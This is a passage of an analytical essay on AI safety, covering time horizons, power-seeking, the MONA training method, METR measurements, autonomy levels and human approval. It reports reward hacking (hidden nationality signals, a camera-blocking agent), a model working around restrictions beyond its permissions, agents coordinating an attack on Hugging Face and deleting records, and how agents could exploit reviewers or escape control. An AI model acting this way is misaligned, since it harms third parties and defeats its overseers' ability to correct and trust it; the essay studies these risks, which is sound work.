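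The three horizons also matter for safety in different ways. The objective horizon affects whether a system has a motive to gain power, and the coherence horizon affects whether it could carry out a slow scheme to get it. The task horizon is mostly a measure of capability.

### Why a short objective weakens the motive for power

Money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, so a capable system may have a reason to acquire them. But acquiring them usually takes effort now and brings benefits later, so a system that gives little weight to later benefits has less reason to acquire them.

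Reinforcement learning expresses this weight as a discount factor, *g*, between 0 and 1. A reward one step away counts *g* times as much as a reward now, a reward two steps away counts *g*² times as much, and so on. Suppose that a resource costs 10 now and yields 1 at every later step. The yield is worth

*g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = *g* / (1 − *g*)

The resource is worth acquiring only if its discounted yield is more than 10. At a discount factor of *g* = 0.90, the yield is worth 9, so the system should leave the resource alone. At *g* = 0.95, it is worth 19, so the system should acquire it. The break-even point is 10/11, or about 0.91, so a fairly small change in *g* can reverse the decision.

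The result also depends on how much reward the system must give up to get the resource. If a more capable system had to give up only 5, getthe resource would be worthwhile at *g* = 0.90 and even at *g* = 0.85, where the yield is worth about 5.7. So a discount factor that keeps a weak system from seeking power may not stop a strong one that gives up less to get it. The length of a step matters too. At *g* = 0.95, a reward 60 steps away counts for about 5 per cent of its undiscounted value. Those 60 steps last an hour if each is a minute, or two months if each is a day.

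Giving a system an objective with a short horizon does not stop it from seeking power that is useful immediately. A system that needs more computing power to finish today's task has a reason to take it today. A short horizon also does not protect people from a fatal mistake in the design of a nanomachine.

A trained system's objective horizon is also hard to know. Developers choose how far ahead training counts rewards, but that doesn't tell them what the system has learned to value. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, said in a June 2026 podcast interview that reinforcement learning was running over a week at most, not over years. He thought the natural prediction was that models would learn to grab short-term reward rather than develop the ambitious long-term goals behind most arguments about power-seeking. That seems a reasonable default, but language models also learn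 from text by people who care about their grandchildren and their place in history. Yudkowsky's point about evolution, that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants another, applies here too.

A system with a short objective horizon can still be useful for a pivotal act. If its objective covers only the next hour, it has no reason to pursue a benefit that comes a year or more later, but the people running it can pursue that benefit and give the system one piece of work at a time.

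In 2024 Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues argued in Science that regulators should treat "long-term planning agents" as a separate class. They meant algorithms designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal better over a long period. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind could get the most reward by taking control of whatever supplies the reward and stopping people from interfering.

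Cohen and his colleagues thought that testing couldn't settle whether a very capable long-term planning agent was safe. A test that gives the agent a real chance to escape human control is dangerous, and an agent that recognises a test may behave well until it is over. They proposed that governments control the resources needed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and forbid developers to build them.

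Whether a system belongs to the proposed class depends on the time horizon of its objective. The forestry program would belong, though it is far too weak for anyone to ban, while an AI that does a year's work in a day for an immediate reward might not. This is a sensible place to draw the line if the main worry is a system's motive to seek power. However, regulators would have to decide what counts as a long horizon, and the calculation above suggests that the threshold should depend on how capable the system is.

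### An agent that loses the thread

Ngo described an agent with a short coherence horizon, which experiments well for hours or days but forgets what it is doing after a week or a month. He compared it to GPT-3, which could not stay coherent over a long text. He argued that long-term memory is a specific skill, so an agent that never trained for it might lack it, even if it could reason in very general and powerful ways in the short term.

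In reply, Yudkowsky suggested limiting the attention window, which he thought would reduce the danger without removing it. Ngo expected that developers could also get such a limit automatically by training agents in environments where a long attention span brings no benefit.

One of Yudkowsky's worries was leakage. Anything the system can still access may carry information past the limit about earlier events that affected it. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, each layer can draw on a certain number of tokens, but what it draws on already contains information that the layer below gathered from further back. According to *Introduction to Transformers* (2023), two layers with a window of *n* tokens can together draw on 2*n* − 1. By the same reasoning, 50 layers with a window of 1,000 tokens could draw on nearly 50,000. A software agent that can save files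 can get around the limit even more easily by writing down what it is doing and reading the note later.

Yudkowsky also worried that a system might cope with a longer window than the one it trained on. His example was Transformer-XL, a 2019 language model that processes text in chunks and lets each chunk draw on earlier ones. As he remembered it, the model trained with a window of about 380 tokens and then worked with about 4,000. The Transformer-XL paper reports smaller increases. On one collection of Wikipedia text, its developers trained with an attention length of 384 and tested with 1,600. On another, which they split into single characters, they trained with 784 and tested with 3,800. Yudkowsky seems to have combined the lower number from one experiment with the higher number from the other, which made increases of roughly four- and fivefold look like a tenfold one.

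The correction weakens Ngo's example but doesn't refute his claim. He wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase, and said he would be only a little surprised by a hundredfold one. If he is right, an agent trained to work for a day might work for a week or longer without anyone intending it, and its builders would have to test for this.

A short coherence horizon also limits how long a system can work on something more than how much it can do in that time. An agent that forgets everything after a day can't resume an unfinished plan the next morning or gain people's trust over a year, but it could still hack a company or design a virus within the day.

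People could still use such an agent for a long project by keeping the records themselves and giving it a new assignment each day. They could also inspect the results and change course after each day's work. This would help with a pivotal act only if the work divides into pieces that take a day or less and people understand the pieces well enough to put them together.

### Long tasks and wanting

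Nate Soares thinks that people can't get the benefits of long-horizon work without the dangers of agency. He made the argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), which responds to people who say that language models turned out not to want much. He describes his own post as vague and its main point as almost tautological. The argument goes roughly like this:

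1. To complete a long task, a system has to get a large, complicated world into a particular state while things it didn't expect keep going wrong.
2. A system that wanders off towards a new target at every obstacle won't reliably succeed. One that does succeed has to notice obstacles, get around them and return to the same target.
3. Returning to a target from many starting points and despite many obstacles is what Soares means by wanting it "in the behaviorist sense".

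So systems that are better at long tasks should also want things more in this sense, though Soares makes no claim about feelings. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

He adds, with less argument, that the system needn't want what its developers trained it to achieve. Like Yudkowsky, he points to evolution, which left humans wanting good meals and admiring friends instead of as many descendants as possible. If an AI also ends up with various goals that merely correlated with success in training, it will be skilled at overcoming obstacles to goals nobody chose, including attempts to shut it down.

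The first two steps are hard to deny for work in a changing world but less convincing for design. A commenter accepted the argument for planning, where surprises keep occurring, but wasn't sure it applied to designing something. Many of the difficulties an engineer runs into arise on paper, and overcoming them doesn't require resisting other people.

Some evidence supports the second step. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability come before reliable performance on long tasks, and tests these abilities with simple artificial exercises. Scores on an adaptability exercise based on developmental psychology correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Three other exercises had correlations above 0.8. These results are preliminary. Newer models also tend to be better at everything,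 so tests of almost any two useful skills might correlate strongly.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected to the third step. If someone asks a language model how to achieve X despite whatever has gone wrong, it will suggest ways around the obstacles, and it may succeed if it has the means to act. By Soares's definition, the model wants X, but the user can make it want Y by changing the question. Arguments about AI takeover depend on a system whose goals people can't control or test, and Christiano thought the argument shifted from the first meaning of "want" to the second.

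One defender replied that Soares has shown that long tasks go with wanting, and that whether the wants will be visible and controllable is a separate question, still open to debate. That is a fair reading of the post's title, but the defender concedes most of what matters for passive safety, because a system that wants only what its user asks for doesn't resist shutdown for reasons of its own.

Another commenter questioned whether a long task requires anything to want a distant outcome. An AI could spend six months on a project while a person rates each hour of its work by how much it seems to help, and the AI might care only about the next rating. Companies also achieve long-term goals through employees who mostly don't share them. An earlier comment by Soares suggests he might answer that a plan for the real world can't be a fixed list of steps, so people would need an adviser that keeps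 reasoning as results come in, and they would have to align that adviser. But this doesn't show that the adviser must care about anything beyond its next piece of advice.

A later review of the post listed three ways to avoid disaster even if the connection holds. An AI might want to finish a long task but want to act with integrity even more, as some people do. Its desire to finish might take a form that never makes betrayal attractive, even in unfamiliar situations. Or people might not build AIs that complete long tasks by themselves. Only the last makes the AI weak, since the other two depend on getting its goals right.

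Soares and his critics have had trouble finding a test. One critic predicted that by December 2025 an AI could write a novel as good as a typical one from an American bookshop while remaining about as "tool-like" as GPT-4. Others pointed out that nobody had said how to measure tool-likeness, which was what they disagreed about.

### Training an agent one step at a time

Rewarding an AI for each hour's work is close to Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a method that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested at Google DeepMind. MONA shortens the objective horizon and tries to keep the task horizon long.

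Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions with the highest total of present and future rewards. MONA leaves the future rewards out and adds an overseer's judgment of whether the action will be useful later:

Ordinary training: reward now + *g* × next reward + *g*² × the reward after that + …

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval of this step

MONA sets the discount factor to zero, so the later yield of the resource in the earlier example would never make it worth 10 to the agent. The agent would buy it only if the overseer thought buying it was a good idea. Any long-term planning in the agent's behaviour should therefore come from plans the overseer can follow.

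MONA targets reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Some hacks take several steps, each of which may look harmless. The paper proves that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards in a task. Under MONA, the incentive covers only the current state, reward and approval. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, but not by preparing a trick for later.

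The researchers tried this in three small settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests.
- A language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary.
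- An agent in a simple grid world had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with a box so that it could score twice.

The loan example shows how hard such tricks can be to spot. In one transcript, a Welsh woman had $355 a year left after her expenses, and the summary described her finances favourably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary called for careful consideration of her "extremely low margin". The monitor looked for mentions of nationality and found none.

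MONA prevented the multi-step trick in all three settings. In the two with language models, it used the same rewards as ordinary training. It earned less measured reward, because an agent that ignores future rewards collects fewer of them. In the programming task, MONA's programs earned less reward but were better, judging by a separate set of high-quality tests. In the loan task, MONA scored about as well as a model can without knowing the nationality. This score was lower than ordinary training's, but it was the result the designers wanted.

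MONA would be a disadvantage wherever a surprising strategy is also a good one. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have approved it. They don't recommend the method for current systems and see it as preparation for much more capable ones.

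The approval also has to come from a prediction. When the researchers let another copy of the loan model finish the task and used the result as approval, the hidden signals came back. MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, so each step has to be too small for the agent to do anything disastrous, and a very capable agent may have to be limited to very small steps.

The tasks in these experiments were far shorter than a year-long project. Both language-model tasks had just two steps, and only the grid world involved longer sequences. The method also removes one reason for training to produce long-term schemes, but it doesn't guarantee that none will appear. The paper cites Ngo, who argued in 2020 that a system with short-sighted training might still learn to plan ahead.

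People can often recognise a good plan that they would never have thought of, so MONA can achieve more than they could alone. But its overseers have to see the merit of each step before anyone tries it. A MONA agent might therefore find a weak pivotal act if at least one act that would end the AI race is like a proof that people can follow once they see it, but it won't if every such act is like AlphaGo's move.

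### What METR measures

The task horizon is the easiest of the three to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each model several times on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the human completion time at which its predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

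*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon measure, estimated a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the same set of tasks.

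METR's 16-hour horizon describes how hard a task is by human standards, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The figure therefore doesn't directly measure coherence, and it doesn't measure at all how far into the future a model's objective extends.

METR's time-horizon measurements give some indirect evidence about coherence. Its typical long task resembles repairing a complicated system in which each fix reveals another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, both of which Soares would expect.

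The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR times people who are new to the project, so an employee who already knows it would often be faster. Models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AIs. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. He argues that horizons on that work are far shorter, and that OpenAI's horizon at 80 per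 cent reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicts.

METR has since added harder tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some call for judgment. When models designed new evaluations for AI systems, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

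A model can't practice a pivotal act such as ending the AI race in repeated runs with automatic checks, so its planning horizon on software tasks may greatly overstate its horizon on the strategy for the act. The software horizon may still be a good guide to how well the model could break into computers.

### What goes wrong on long runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes problems with an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. During limited use inside the company, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's usual tests had not revealed, and the company paused access to it.

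Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it, sometimes going beyond what its users had allowed. This is a good example of the connection Soares predicted between long tasks and overcoming obstacles. But in most of the incidents OpenAI describes, the model went too far in pursuing a task someone had given it. The incidents are evidence about its task and coherence horizons but not its objective horizon, because they don't show that it had a long-term goal of its own.

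Long runs also made the model harder to supervise. Many safeguards check one action at a time, but a series of acceptable-looking actions can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. MONA is designed to keep training from rewarding such sequences. OpenAI instead built a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. OpenAI also turned the earlier failures into new tests. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

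One of the problems came from too little coherence. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to retain instructions kept them aligned for longer. A model may retain its goal but not its constraints, and in that case a longer coherence horizon makes it safer.

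## Autonomy: what a system does without human approval

The monitor that OpenAI built for its long-running model lets the model work and calls in a person if something looks wrong. A stricter approach would require a person to approve each action before an AI takes it. An AI restricted this way would be weak in autonomy, even if it were brilliant, well informed and single-minded, because its only permitted way to affect the world would be through people.

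### A thermostat and a strategist

A thermostat switches the heating on and off all winter without human approval, so it has a lot of autonomy but almost no agency. A political strategist under house arrest may have the opposite combination if she spends every day planning her return to power but guards read each of her letters before posting it.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, give a similar pair of software examples. One agent can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching. The other has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback. They say the second has less autonomy but more agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Giving a system more tools can therefore increase its agency. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) also separates autonomy from agency, and counts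 a new tool as added agency only if it lets the system achieve something it couldn't before. This sense of agency is closer to capability combined with access than to the pursuit of outcomes.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) uses "autonomy" and "agency" "almost interchangeably" because autonomy is the only component of agency varied in its experiments. In one experiment, about 160 people each read one of three stories in which an AI hacks bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much the AI and its user were to blame.

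| Who chose what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose both the goal (money) and the method (hacking) | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the method | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both | 73 | 49 |

People blamed the AI much more when it had chosen the method, but it made little difference if it had also chosen the goal. The shared vocabulary causes no trouble within the experiment, but the stories differ in who picks the goal and the method, which is closer to what this discussion calls agency. An AI could choose both and still need human approval for every transfer, or choose neither and work all night unsupervised.

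*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses "autonomous" in another sense, for an agent over which nobody retains authority. By that definition, an agent that works alone for a month isn't autonomous if its owner can still withdraw its mandate. Calling an AI "not autonomous" may therefore mean that people check its steps, that people set its goals, or only that someone has the right to stop it, even if nobody looks at what it does.

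### Five roles for the user

Engineers have graded autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for operating undersea machines remotely, and mentions the car industry's levels of automated driving. For AI agents, it adopts Feng and colleagues' five-level scale, which defines each level by what is left for the user to do.

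Feng and colleagues illustrate the scale with one agent, which is asked for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. The request, model and tools are the same at every level.

| Level | The user's role | What the agent does | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summarizes reports and completes code while the user runs the project | The agent acts only when the user asks or agrees |
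| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the work with the user | The user can edit the plan and take over any of the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and leads the research, and asks the user for preferences and expert advice | The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone and returns only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential action signed off | The user can approve or refuse |
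| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report alone and works around any obstacles | The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch |

The scale describes a deployment, since the same model can work at any of the five levels. Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. They suggest that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would lapse if the developer gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a new environment.

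The proposed test for an agent's autonomy level separates autonomy from capability less cleanly. An evaluator has the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then adds help until it succeeds. An agent that succeeds alone gets level 5. One that gets a lower level may have failed alone because its designers made it wait for approval, or because it wasn't good enough. In the second case, a better model could raise the agent's level even if the designers didn't decide to give it more freedom.

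On this scale, the "user" can also be another AI. An agent that waits for a second AI to approve every step would be at level 1, even if no person reviewed any of the steps. That may be a good safeguard, but its value depends on whether the second AI is trustworthy.

### How much autonomy agents get in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence on how people set levels of autonomy. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email) by agents that its customers had built on its models. About 73 per cent of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible.

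Anthropic found that people were less involved in harder tasks. Humans had some involvement in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, like editing a line of code, but in 67 per cent on complex ones, like writing a compiler or finding unknown security holes. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. Users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and those who had completed about 750 did it in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every action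 to watching and stepping in.

Most Claude Code turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases, so greater capability probably doesn't explain all of the increase. Users seem to have been giving the agent more autonomy. The model's own behaviour matters too, because Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

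These figures have a large margin of error. Claude classified whether a person was involved, and Anthropic's review showed that it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic also couldn't see checks that customers made later in their own systems. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026, so people may well give agents more freedom now.

Anthropic argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action an agent takes, because they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its data suggest that users tend to stop requiring approval for each step as they gain experience. Anyone who relies on low autonomy for safety therefore depends on a setting that users tend to relax.

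### The retyped DNA sequence

Yudkowsky thinks human approval adds little safety if the system is capable enough. When Ngo suggested a planner that only writes plans for people to look at, Yudkowsky asked him to consider a superintelligence that designs nanomachines. It could send DNA sequences directly to a laboratory that makes proteins, or people could read the sequences and retype them into an email. He saw no obvious difference in safety between the two, because the person is one more link in the causal chain from the AI to the proteins.

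Item 2 of *AGI Ruin* requires only a "medium-bandwidth channel" to the world, and such a person may be enough to provide one. Bandwidth is the amount of information a channel can carry in a given time. Yudkowsky doesn't put a number on "medium", but a person at a keyboard can carry quite a lot. DNA has four letters, so each letter carries two bits, and three letters specify one amino acid. The gene for a protein of 300 amino acids therefore has 900 letters, or 1,800 bits. Someone who types three letters a second can copy it in five minutes. People could narrow the channel to a few bits by having the AI choose from a short list of their own plans, but such a list is unlikely to include one that would end the AI race.

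Feng and colleagues make a similar point about much less capable agents. Some AI companies' safety rules treat an agent as riskier if it can complete certain tasks alone, such as earning its own money. A level 5 agent might pass that test while a level 4 agent fails it. Feng and colleagues argue that the two are about equally risky if the level 4 agent needs only a simple approval from its user.

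The DNA example is very favourable to Yudkowsky's argument. Nobody can look at 900 letters and see what an unfamiliar protein will do, so the person who retypes them can't review them. The strategist's guards would be just as useless if she wrote in a cipher they couldn't break, but they could stop many of her plans if she had to write in plain language about matters they understood. The example shows that a person in the chain doesn't automatically make a system safe, but it doesn't show how much a competent reviewer could do.

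### When approval helps

Approval protects people when the reviewer can judge the proposed step. A shop manager can tell whether a refund is reasonable, and a programmer can often see that a command will delete the wrong files. A reviewer of DNA orders could use software that compares each order with a list of known toxins and viruses. The software would catch a copy of something on the list but might miss a dangerous protein that nobody had made before.

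The reviewer also has to keep paying attention. Feng and colleagues worry that people who approve one request after another will start to rubber-stamp them, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this by gradually getting a bored user to approve riskier actions. Training on people's ratings can make this worse because it rewards an AI for getting approval by any means.

Approval can also help when the danger comes from speed, the number of actions or an accident, even if the reviewer isn't especially clever. In 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent many unintended orders and lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. A clerk who had to confirm each order would probably have noticed the problem within the first few. A person who spends 30 seconds on each step can approve only 960 in an eight-hour day, while a program that takes ten steps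 a second can complete 288,000 in the same time.

A scheme with many steps also gives even a poor reviewer many chances to notice it. Suppose that a reviewer has a 5 per cent chance of recognizing any one harmful step. The chance of catching at least one of *n* such steps is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

A reviewer who has a 5 per cent chance of detecting a problem in any single step has about a 92 per cent chance of detecting one in at least one of 50 steps, assuming the chances are independent. If all 50 steps look innocent for the same reason, the reviewer may miss every one.

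Approval is most useful against clumsy or lengthy misbehaviour, and least useful against one brilliant step that nobody understands. This is a problem for a weak pivotal act, which by definition needs an AI because people can't already do it. Feng and colleagues note that involving users may even introduce errors when the information is too complex for them to follow. As with MONA, approval would help much only if people could easily check the act once the AI had found it.

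Approving a plan is also different from approving each action that follows. In "burn all GPUs", the operators would approve the nanomachines' design once, and the machines would then take an enormous number of actions that nobody could approve individually. The AI that designed them might have had no autonomy until then. If people instead carried out an act slowly, one reversible step at a time, reviewers could check much more of it, provided that rival labs didn't finish first.

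### Autonomy granted and autonomy taken

All of this concerns autonomy that people grant, but a system can also take autonomy by doing things its operators haven't allowed. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how an agent's designers intend it to operate, so their five levels measure only granted autonomy. Yudkowsky's list of dangerous cases includes both kinds, since one of his systems has permission to build nanomachines and others get onto the internet without permission.

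In August 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR, described a serious case of AI agents acting without human approval. The report found that OpenAI's agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 of these agents isolated from one another, but around 700 of them joined the attack, according to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). OpenAI published its own report the same day, confirmed METR's figure and called the incident a "warning shot", according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

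A permission is something people allow a system to do, whereas a weakness is a lack of ability in the system itself. A locked door holds a person only if she can't pick the lock, so other people's safety depends on both the lock and her lack of skill. Similarly, if an AI stays within its permissions because it can't get around them, its successor may be able to, even with the same permissions. An AI that could get around them but chooses not to is safe because of its goals, so it isn't passively safe.

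OpenAI responded to the attack with stronger isolation, tighter limits on internet access and additional safeguards. These measures are sensible, but people have to maintain them and improve them as the agents improve, so they are more like the controls on Yudkowsky's reactor than the harmlessness of his sponge.

The incident tested isolation, and presumably nobody was approving every step that 1,200 agents took. Agents that had to wait for a person's approval before each action would have had far fewer opportunities. But software has to enforce the approval requirement, and the Washington Examiner reports that the agents had already hacked OpenAI's internal systems before they attacked Hugging Face. Some models also tried to delete or alter records of what they had done, and a user at level 5 has only such records to use in deciding whether to press the off-switch. To find out whether a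 system will stay at low autonomy, developers therefore have to test what it can do when it tries to get past the approval step.

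## Whether a system can be weak in one respect and strong in another

Developers can decide how much autonomy to give an AI, but they may have less say in how good it is at getting past their limits, because that skill may come with the other skills they wanted. A weak pivotal act needs a system that is strong in whatever the act requires and weak in whatever would make it dangerous, so it matters whether strengths tend to arrive together. This tendency is coupling, and the word can refer to three different claims:

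- Logical coupling means that strength on one dimension requires strength on another, so no possible design could have one without the other.
- Training coupling means that the methods developers actually use tend to produce both strengths together, although other methods might not.
- Competitive coupling means that developers could build a system with only one of the strengths, but it would lose out to systems that have both.

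A single counterexample refutes logical coupling. AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures very well but pursues no goals, so capability can't logically require agency. A counterexample would be little evidence against training coupling if it took decades of special effort to build, or against competitive coupling if nobody wanted to use it.

In his dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky defended training coupling. "Very very little is universally necessary over the design space," he said. He imagined a textbook from a hundred years in the future that lists the simple methods that turned out to work. With it, he said, people could build a superintelligence that thinks 2 + 2 = 5, which would be about as uncoupled as a mind can get. But nobody has the book, and he doesn't expect people to have time to write it. He compared its contents to the ReLU, a function that could have been explained to neural network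 researchers in a sentence, but they spent decades using the more complicated sigmoid before finding that the ReLU worked better.

Yudkowsky counts anything that reliably finds good plans as consequentialist by definition. That definition doesn't specify how broad the planner's knowledge is, how far into the future its objective extends, or how much it does without approval.

### Deep and shallow patterns

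Yudkowsky explains training coupling by distinguishing deep problem-solving patterns from shallow ones. A shallow pattern works on cases that closely resemble the training data. A deep pattern captures something about how the problem works, so it also applies to cases that look quite different. A child who has memorized the times tables has shallow patterns for multiplication, while one who understands what multiplication does can use it to work out how much carpet a room needs.

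Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that a rough test is to give the system an example slightly outside its training data and see whether it fails. Yudkowsky wanted to illustrate this with a language model that could work out 27 × 18 but not the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres. He conceded, however, that Codex, OpenAI's 2021 code-writing model, had shown the two abilities to be very close. His example shows how hard it is to predict where shallow patterns will fail.

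Deep patterns could cause coupling because a hard problem contains many smaller ones. Training could find a separate trick for each, or a few overlapping patterns that help with all of them. Yudkowsky expects many kinds of search to find the overlapping patterns first. For example, splitting a goal into smaller goals helps people prove major theorems by proving minor ones first, but it is equally useful for planning a burglary. Yudkowsky bases his claim about red cars and blue cars on this reasoning.

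In their next conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed why such patterns would carry over so far. Yudkowsky said that the human brain is large but the coherence in it is simple, and that simple patterns can carry over to situations with only a weak resemblance to the original. His favourite evidence was the Apollo programme, in which people went to the Moon though evolution had shaped them to run around the savannah.

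If this is right, deep patterns connect capability to breadth and agency, because the same habits of thought help a system work in many subjects and achieve goals. They don't obviously connect capability to the other dimensions. A system with many deep patterns might still have goals that extend only an hour ahead, and its operators would still decide whether it had to wait for approval.

Yudkowsky and Soares both expected AIs built from shallow patterns to be too weak to save or destroy the world. Soares admitted he had been surprised by how much shallow patterns could already do. Language models have since become much more capable, which could mean that shallow patterns are more powerful than he thought or that training now produces deep ones. The progress since 2021 doesn't show which is true, because there is no agreed way to tell shallow patterns from deep ones.

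### Plans and lasers

Soares used the laser comparison to explain why a powerful plan would resist shutdown, but it is also an argument for coupling. An ordinary lamp spreads its light in every direction, while the light waves in a laser travel in step, so a laser can cut steel with much less energy than a lamp would scatter around a room. Similarly, the parts of a plan add up only if they serve the same goal.

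Yudkowsky, who introduced the image, stressed that nothing has to enforce this order from above. In a long piece of arithmetic, each step only has to follow from earlier ones, yet the chain ends in a true statement about numbers. He saw the same kind of coherence in a cat that crosses a room without tripping over itself. An engineer might therefore find no part of a system that contains its goal, even if the system pursues that goal very effectively.

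Soares also compares planning to picturing a maze. The picture can be accurate only to the extent that the imagined walls depend on evidence about the real ones. A person may leave out distant corridors or add a wall to please somebody, but neither makes the picture more accurate. Similarly, a plan can be partly muddled, but it works to the extent that its parts serve the same goal. Soares thinks ordinary training pushes plans towards coherence much as it pushes beliefs towards truth. An expert could design a mind whose plans always fail in one chosen respect, but Soares doesn't expect such a mind to arise by accident.

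This is a good argument that long, successful plans are coherent, but coherence doesn't determine how powerful a plan is. A laser pointer is as much a laser as an industrial cutter, and a plan for baking a cake can be perfectly coherent without endangering anyone. The laser comparison links success at long tasks to how well the parts of a plan fit together, and so to the persistence that Soares calls wanting. It doesn't show that the planner must know about many subjects or have aims beyond the task.

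Soares guessed that Ngo might accept all this and still hope to save the world without lasers, citing AlphaGo, GPT and AlphaFold as reasons for optimism. He later said that a main disagreement was whether "non-scary cognition" could end the acute risk period.

### Traits that go together in people

Ngo's answer to training coupling builds on his view that humans are a misleading guide to AI. The same person can often do science, remember a plan for years, want things badly and outmanoeuvre a rival, but Ngo thought humans combine these traits because of their evolutionary history. He expected a network that only answers questions to lack many of them, because they would do little to improve its performance in training.

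He thought this was true even of self-knowledge. Nearly every organism has some model of itself, but he thought it would be very hard for an AI to acquire one by accident. Yudkowsky thought training might easily produce one if it helped even slightly with the main task.

Ngo's argument depends on what developers train their systems to do. They have since trained language models to use computers and finish long jobs, so much of the protection he described no longer applies to the leading systems. He may still be right about a network that never had such training.

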